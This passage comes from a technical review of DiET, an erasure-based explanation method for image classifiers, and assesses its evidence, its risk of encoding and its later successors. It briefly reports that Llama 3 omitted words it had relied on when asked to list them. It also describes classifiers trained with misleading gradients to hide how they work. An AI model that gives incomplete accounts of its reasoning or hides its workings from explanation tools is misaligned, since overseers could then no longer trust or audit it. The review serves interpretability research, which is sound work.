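Jethani and colleagues found this trick in jointly trained explainers, where the selector classifies the picture itself and encodes the answer for the predictor in its choice of pixels. Their test, EVAL-X, gives the masked pictures to a separate network that was trained on random masks and so hasn't learned the code. Under EVAL-X, the accuracy of L2X, the system that recognised digits from a single pixel, fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, which is about chance. INVASE, another joint method, fell from 93.1% to 50.3%. Their own method, REAL-X, trains its predictor on random masks so that it can't learn the selector's code, and its accuracy fell only from 93.8%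 to 86.7%.

DiET stores each mask as a separate list of numbers and adjusts it using the classifier's gradients. It has no selector network to produce a mask shape from the image, so it is harder for mask shapes to become a code that passes information to the classifier.

It could still happen, though. Suppose that in an early round the masks for camels keep more patches on the left and those for cows keep more on the right. Step 4 then trains the copy to answer "camel" when the right side is flat grey, and the copy may learn to use the position of the grey as a clue. If it does, patches on the left will preserve the answer better in the next round, and the search will keep more of them, perhaps instead of patches that show the hump. The penalty for departing from the original model doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to full pictures.

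Bhalla and colleagues also tested DiET's masks on the original models, which had never trained on masked pictures and so couldn't have learned to read a code in the masks. These models generally kept their performance better with DiET's rankings than with gradient-based ones. This makes a pure code like L2X's unlikely, but a mask could still combine real content with some encoding.

The choice of filler affects the risk of leakage. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, describe a shop that sells ice cream only when the temperature is at least 25°C. If erased values become 0, a jointly trained pair can erase the temperature on every warm day and treat the 0 as a sign of warmth. Its predictions stay perfect, but temperature, the only feature that matters, seems irrelevant on those days. Ellinson and colleagues replace each erased value with a random draw from that feature's values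 elsewhere in the data. They found no leakage in their experiments, even with highly correlated features.

DiET's random colour gives some of this protection, since no single shade always marks erased pixels. But all the erased patches in a picture have the same colour, so their outline stays visible. Drawing each pixel separately, as Ellinson and colleagues do for each feature, might not help much with photographs. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so independently drawn ones would look like static, which is as easy to spot as a grey patch.

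Puli and colleagues define an explanation as encoding when the choice of what to show carries information about the label beyond the content shown. This can happen without a secret code. In one of their experiments, each picture had four patches, and a red or blue patch determined which of two animal photographs set the label. A correct explanation therefore needs both the colour and the relevant animal. When they limited REAL-X to one patch, it always showed the relevant animal and left out the colour. *Hide&Seek* lists REAL-X among the methods that avoid leakage, but this result shows that it can still encode when the limit is too tight for a correct explanation.

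DiET could end up with the same masks if its rounding schedule went down to one patch. The training loss would push the tuned model to give the right answer with only the relevant animal visible, and the model could do so by classifying whichever animal was left. The colour patch would then look irrelevant, although the classifier needs it on the full picture. This is a reason to stop the schedule early and distrust very small masks.

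Encoding can also arise without joint training. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3, a language model, to judge film reviews that contained two adjectives and a sentence showing which one described the film. They told it to select every word it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that described the film but left out the sentence showing this.

A user can test DiET's masks for encoding with EVAL-X, which scores masked pictures using a separate network trained on random masks. If the tuned model does well on the masked pictures and the EVAL-X network does badly, the masks probably encode the answer, though the network may also do badly because learning to handle every possible mask is difficult. A good score doesn't rule out encoding, since Puli and colleagues proved that EVAL-X can rank an encoding explanation above a non-encoding one. ROAR is worse for this purpose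 because it can give an encoding explanation the highest possible score. Puli and colleagues' own measure, STRIPE-X, is the EVAL-X score minus a penalty for whatever the choice of patches reveals about the label. With a large enough penalty and accurate estimates, it ranks every encoding explanation below every non-encoding one, but it requires training another network to estimate the penalty.

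## Checking the result: the tests, their numbers and what they leave open

Bhalla and colleagues tested DiET on digits, chest X-rays and faces. Each time, the original model was a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, and it classified more than 96% of the test pictures correctly. Nobody knows which pixels of an ordinary photograph carry information about its label, so the researchers used pictures containing clues they knew about in advance.

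### Three datasets

In Hard MNIST, Bhalla and colleagues count every pixel of the large digit as signal and everything else, decoy digits included, as distractor. But a classifier may not need the whole digit. A 9 differs from a 4 mainly at the top, so a mask that leaves out the stem could be faithful and still score badly. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) advise against testing faithfulness with answers that people supply, because such tests favour explanations that match what people think the model should do.

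The chest X-rays come from a dataset for diagnosing pneumonia. Bhalla and colleagues added a small, barely perceptible patch of noise at a random place in every "normal" picture. The classifier's accuracy was 100%, but fell to 0% when they moved the patch to the pneumonia pictures. So the classifier was detecting the patch and ignoring the lungs. This ground truth is the most convincing of the three because it comes from the classifier's behaviour.

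The patch alone isn't the ground truth under the formal definition, because lungs with pneumonia look different from healthy ones. The rest of the X-ray therefore also carries information about the label and can't all be distractor. The patch duplicates that information, which also violates the theorem's non-redundancy condition. The X-rays therefore test whether DiET finds what the model uses, not whether it finds everything informative in the data.

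The third set is part of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, sorted by hair colour into dark, blonde and grey. Bhalla and colleagues made glasses correlate with dark hair. They judged the masks by eye because the photographs contain other, unlisted clues, so there is no ground truth. Every method except plain gradients found the glasses. Only DiET marked the hair of blonde people, and for grey-haired people it marked hair, wrinkles and bow ties.

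The other methods marked the eyes of blonde people. Bhalla and colleagues count this as a mistake because eyes don't distinguish the classes. But if glasses are more common among people with dark hair, then eyes without glasses are evidence against dark hair, and the other methods may have been partly right to mark them.

An erasure method can't show that a classifier relied on the absence of a feature. If you paint over a pair of bare eyes, the picture still has no glasses in it. The same problem affects the X-rays, where the classifier predicts "pneumonia" when there is no patch of noise. A pneumonia image painted entirely grey has no patch, so the classifier should still predict "pneumonia", and the smallest sufficient mask is empty. If the rounding schedule forces the mask to keep something, the choice is arbitrary. A doctor looking at that mask couldn't tell that the diagnosis depended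 on the missing patch.

### Finding the right pixels

For a picture with n signal pixels, Bhalla and colleagues took the n pixels that each method ranked highest and computed the IoU with the true ones. They report these averages:

| Method | Hard MNIST | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| DiET | 0.461 | 0.821 |
| B-cos network | 0.465 | did not converge |
| FullGrad | 0.389 | 0.528 |
| GradCAM | 0.295 | 0.000 |
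| SmoothGrad | 0.252 | 0.045 |
| Plain gradients | 0.117 | 0.017 |
| SHAP | 0.036 | 0.016 |

FullGrad, which Srinivas co-invented, adds contributions from the network's inner layers to the input gradient. GradCAM combines coarse feature maps from late in the network. Bhalla and colleagues attribute its result of zero to a bias towards the centre of the image. A B-cos network is an inherently interpretable image classifier.

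When two regions are the same size, an IoU of 0.461 means they share about 63% of their pixels, and 0.821 means about 90%. DiET's 0.821 on the X-rays is therefore very good. Its 0.461 on Hard MNIST means it missed over a third of the digit, which may not be a fault if the classifier didn't need the missing part. The B-cos network did just as well on Hard MNIST without any mask search.

The test gives every method the correct number of pixels, so the scores measure the ranking of the pixels and not the finished mask. A user doesn't have this number and has to choose the mask's size. The published spreads (0.08 and 0.05 for DiET) describe variation between pictures, not how much the average would change if someone repeated the tuning.

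### Erasing everything else

If an attribution is right, painting over the pixels it ranks lowest should not change the prediction. DiET did best overall when Bhalla and colleagues tested this by painting over growing shares of each picture with the dataset's average colour and measuring how well the model still performed.

The comparison is uneven because Bhalla and colleagues scored DiET's rankings mainly on the tuned model, which had trained on pictures with painted-over areas, and the other methods' rankings on models that hadn't. The B-cos network, which tied with DiET on Hard MNIST's IoU, did much worse here, as one would expect of a network not trained for erasure. DiET's rankings also generally beat the gradient-based ones on the original model, which partly answers this concern. But the researchers don't report computing and scoring the other methods' rankings on the tuned model,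 which would show how much of DiET's lead comes from the model and how much from the masks.

They did isolate the model's part by erasing everything outside the true signal and measuring the change in output. On Hard MNIST the change was 0.107 for the original model and 0.027 for the tuned one, so tuning removed about three quarters of it. On the X-rays the figures were 0.0032 and 0.0009. These are sums of absolute changes over the classes, so 0.0032 means that about 0.16 percentage points of probability moved from one class to the other. (Some software averages over the classes instead. That would make the true Hard MNIST changes ten times as large, but the X-ray ones would still be tiny.)

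So the filler hardly affected the original X-ray classifier, at least when the mask was right. A mask search on that classifier, without tuning, might have found the patch just as well. Bhalla and colleagues cite methods that search for masks on a fixed network, but they don't compare DiET with any of them. This is the most important gap in the experiments, because retraining is the compute-intensive part of DiET and the published figures don't show how much it adds to the mask search.

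On CelebA, which has no true masks, they erased the tuned model's pixels in three different orders and measured its accuracy:

| Share erased | Lowest-ranked first | Random order | Highest-ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.971 | 0.965 | 0.772 |
| 40% | 0.967 | 0.935 | 0.569 |
| 60% | 0.967 | 0.826 | 0.392 |
| 80% | 0.960 | 0.587 | 0.339 |

The tuned model's accuracy clearly depends on how highly the remaining pixels are ranked. With 80% erased, it was right 96% of the time if the top-ranked fifth remained and 34% of the time if the bottom-ranked fifth remained. Guessing among three equally common classes would give 33%. A model can fail to use information that is there, so Bhalla and colleagues go too far in concluding that the pixels outside the marked regions contain no information about the label. Hooker and colleagues had to train new networks to find out what information the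 remaining pixels held, and nobody did that here. The top row also shows that the evidence is spread out, because the model was still right 77% of the time without the top-ranked fifth of the pixels.

### Scoring every explanation on the same model

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) avoid the lopsided comparison, though for text. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. In each batch they left half of the texts intact and hid a random share of the words in the other half, anywhere from none to all. Accuracy on intact text didn't fall on any of 16 datasets, although training took about twice as many passes through the data and was sometimes unstable on two synthetic tasks. They then compared the network's internal values on masked test texts with those on validation texts, and found that the masked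 texts generally no longer produced unusual values.

With a model that could cope with erased words, the researchers could score nine explanation methods on equal terms. They hid the words that each method ranked highest and measured how much further accuracy fell than when they hid random words. On a set of film reviews, plain gradients scored 12.2, hiding one word at a time scored 16.6, and a search for the most damaging order scored 56.4. The search's score is inflated because the search can push the model towards the opposite answer as well as remove its evidence. Even so, methods based on erasure generally did best once the model could cope with erasure, which is the idea behind DiET.

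This work is also relevant to DiET's choice of masks. Bhalla and colleagues avoid training on random masks because they expect it to reduce accuracy. Their own trial supports them. When they applied the true masks, a network trained on random masks changed its output by 0.167 on Hard MNIST and 0.0536 on the X-rays, which is worse than the unmodified original. But RoBERTa also lost accuracy when every training text had hidden words, and leaving half of each batch intact fixed that. The same approach might work for images.

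### Does the tuned model still explain the original?

The tuned model nearly always predicts the same class as the original, which is the evidence that it can stand in for it. When both models received full pictures, their predictions matched 99.6% of the time for Hard MNIST, 100% for the X-rays and 99.5% for CelebA. When the tuned model received the masked picture and the original received the full one, the rates were 98.7%, 100% and 97.5%, respectively.

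Inferring that two models reason alike because their answers match requires what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They list it as an assumption researchers rely on, without endorsing it, and cite experiments in which a second model mimicked the first one's predictions but gave different explanations. The X-rays offer a simpler counterexample, since a classifier that detects the patch and one that reads the lungs perfectly would agree on every picture in the dataset, and you would have to move the patch to tell them apart. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the 2026 paper on Steerling-8B, treats this as a basic obstacle, the Rashomon problem: if many models fit the data equally well for different reasons, even a faithful post hoc explanation of one of them can be arbitrary.

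DiET's training could itself change which features the model relies on. Suppose the original model recognises dark hair from the hair and the glasses together. In some round, the mask for a photograph keeps only the glasses, and the copy is trained to answer "dark" from those alone. In the next round, the glasses preserve the answer even better. If hair and glasses nearly always occur together, the copy's answers on full pictures barely change, so the penalty for departing from the original stays small. The finished mask would then be accurate for the tuned model but misleading about the original.

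Results in the paper's appendix suggest that the two models do differ. With strong random noise added to the Hard MNIST pictures, the tuned model was right 61% of the time and the original 17.6%. On CelebA the original did better, with 43.8% against the tuned model's 33.5%. Bhalla and colleagues present these results as a test of robustness, and the tuned model was more accurate in most settings. But two models that respond so differently to noise are not computing the same thing on every input, even if they agree on clean pictures.

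### Same output, different route

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, studied a related failure inside a single network. They searched for masks that maximised a fixed image classifier's confidence in its original answer, filling the hidden pixels with random plain colours, much as DiET does. They scored the masks by revealing the top-ranked pixels step by step and averaging the probability of that answer. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, their masks scored 0.849, compared with 0.566 for the best established method.

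The optimised masks' high score was a warning sign, because with them the network was reaching the right answer largely through parts that the original prediction hadn't depended on. For each picture, Zhang and McMillan found the channels (the network's internal feature detectors) that supported the answer on the untouched picture. They switched these off one by one until the answer's probability had halved, then repeated the scoring with the same channels off. Established methods kept between 36% and 46% of their scores on the two networks tested, whereas the optimised masks kept 79% on one and 82% on the other. Switching off the same number of random channels made almost no difference to any method.

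They also ran the search on a black picture with a uniform filler of a different colour, so only the pattern of the mask was visible. On six networks, the search still produced the requested class for 93% to 100% of the classes. To prevent this, they blocked any change to the mask that would push the network's internal values further from those for the untouched picture. This cut the success rate on the black picture to 0.1% and brought the share of the score that survived into line with established methods, but it also lowered the score.

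Zhang and McMillan worked with fixed networks and didn't test DiET. DiET should be less vulnerable in some ways, because it looks for a mask that matches the original output, doesn't reward extra confidence, and uses coarse patches that leave less room for intricate patterns. But it is more vulnerable in another way, because it also changes the weights. The tuned model could learn to reach the answer one way for masked pictures and still use another for full ones. Neither loss would detect this, since both compare only outputs and mask sizes.

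A user can check whether the mask works by another route by switching off the channels that support the tuned model's answer on the full picture, then running the model on the masked one. If the model still gives the same answer, the mask probably does work by another route. The check has no agreed threshold for a bad result, and a version for vision transformers, a newer type of image network, didn't clearly separate the optimised masks from respectable methods.

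Comparing the tuned model with the original requires a different experiment, in which both models get the same altered pictures. For the X-rays, one could move the patch to the pneumonia class and check whether the tuned model's accuracy drops to zero, as the original's does. Bhalla and colleagues report this test only for the original. For CelebA, one could use photographs of blonde people with glasses and dark-haired people without them. If both models changed their answers on the same pictures, that would be much stronger evidence that they answer for the same reasons than 99.5% agreement on ordinary pictures. Madsen and colleagues avoid the issue by requiring people to deploy the same model they measure.

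### Classifiers with false gradients

Someone who wants to hide how a classifier works can train it to have misleading gradients. Bhalla and colleagues did this with a published method, adding a term to the training loss that pushes the gradients towards an arbitrary pattern in the top left corner without reducing accuracy. On these classifiers, DiET's IoU was 0.454 for Hard MNIST, almost the same as before, and 0.631 for the X-rays. FullGrad scored 0.333 and 0.004. GradCAM scored 0.040 on Hard MNIST and zero on the X-rays, where SmoothGrad and plain gradients also scored zero. The tuned and original models still agreed at least 97% of the time on full pictures. When the tuned model was given the masked picture instead, agreement on CelebA was 94.6%.

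This is a real advantage over gradient methods, although Bhalla and colleagues are generous in calling DiET "relatively invariant" on the X-rays, where the share of the patch it found fell from about 90% to about 77%. The attack also targeted gradients, and they didn't try one designed against DiET. Such an attack might use an original model built so that tuning shifts its reliance from a clue its owner wants to hide to a harmless clue that appears with it.

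### Stated limits and later methods

Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that DiET needs the model and full access to its training data, and that a mask marks what was important without explaining how the model used it. They also note that finding no shortcut in one model doesn't show that the dataset has none, because another model might learn a shortcut that this one ignored. The July 2023 version also warned about inputs that are all signal. The final discussion omits this warning, but it still applies. A user can check for this problem by repeating the CelebA comparison on their own data. If accuracy falls just as fast when they erase the lowest-ranked pixels first as when they erase the highest-ranked first, the mask hasn't separated important pixels from unimportant ones.

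All the test images resembled the training images. In their 2024 position paper, Lakkaraju, Madsen and colleagues describe unfamiliar data as a challenge for methods of this type. X-rays from a different hospital would have been a natural test of this.

Literature searches have found no later paper that runs DiET or compares another method with it, and none that applies it to text or to a large model. The published tests therefore cover only small image classifiers with a handful of classes, and were all run by the method's inventors. Other work with the same aim has included language models. Besides the RoBERTa experiments, the 2024 position paper cites an earlier project that trained GPT-2, which writes text from left to right, to handle partial inputs.

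For pictures, the closest successor is B-cosification. Bhalla and colleagues had argued that DiET can start from a trained black box, whereas B-cos networks and other inherently interpretable models can't. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, removed much of that advantage a year later by converting trained networks into B-cos ones. A standard layer multiplies its input x by weights w. A B-cos layer computes

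$$|\cos(x,w)|^{B-1}\,\hat{w}^{T}x$$

where ŵ is w scaled to length one and the cosine measures how closely the input lines up with the weights. With B above 1, the layer responds strongly only to inputs that resemble its weights. During training this pushes the weights towards patterns that people can recognise in the picture.

Arya and colleagues rewrite a trained network as an equivalent B-cos network with B = 1, then raise B to 2, remove the constant terms and fine-tune the network to recover its accuracy. For any given picture, the resulting network reduces to a single matrix times the input, so each pixel's contribution is exact. Converting a network this way was faster than training a B-cos network from scratch, by 4.7 times for one convolutional network and 9 times for a vision transformer. They did this on ImageNet and also converted CLIP, a large model that links pictures with text,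 which is well beyond the scale of the DiET experiments.

The converted network is a new model, so it remains an open question why the original network made its predictions. An exact sum of contributions also doesn't predict the effect of erasing a region, because the matrix changes with the picture. DiET is aimed more directly at the effect of erasure.

The self-explaining network in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* comes closest to DiET's definition of an explanation, since its mask is meant to be a small set of features sufficient to determine the prediction. Unlike DiET, it doesn't need a separate search for each image. Its developers report that it predicts about as well as an ordinarily trained network and finds small, faithful sets of features with far less computation than post hoc searches. They don't claim that it explains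 existing models.
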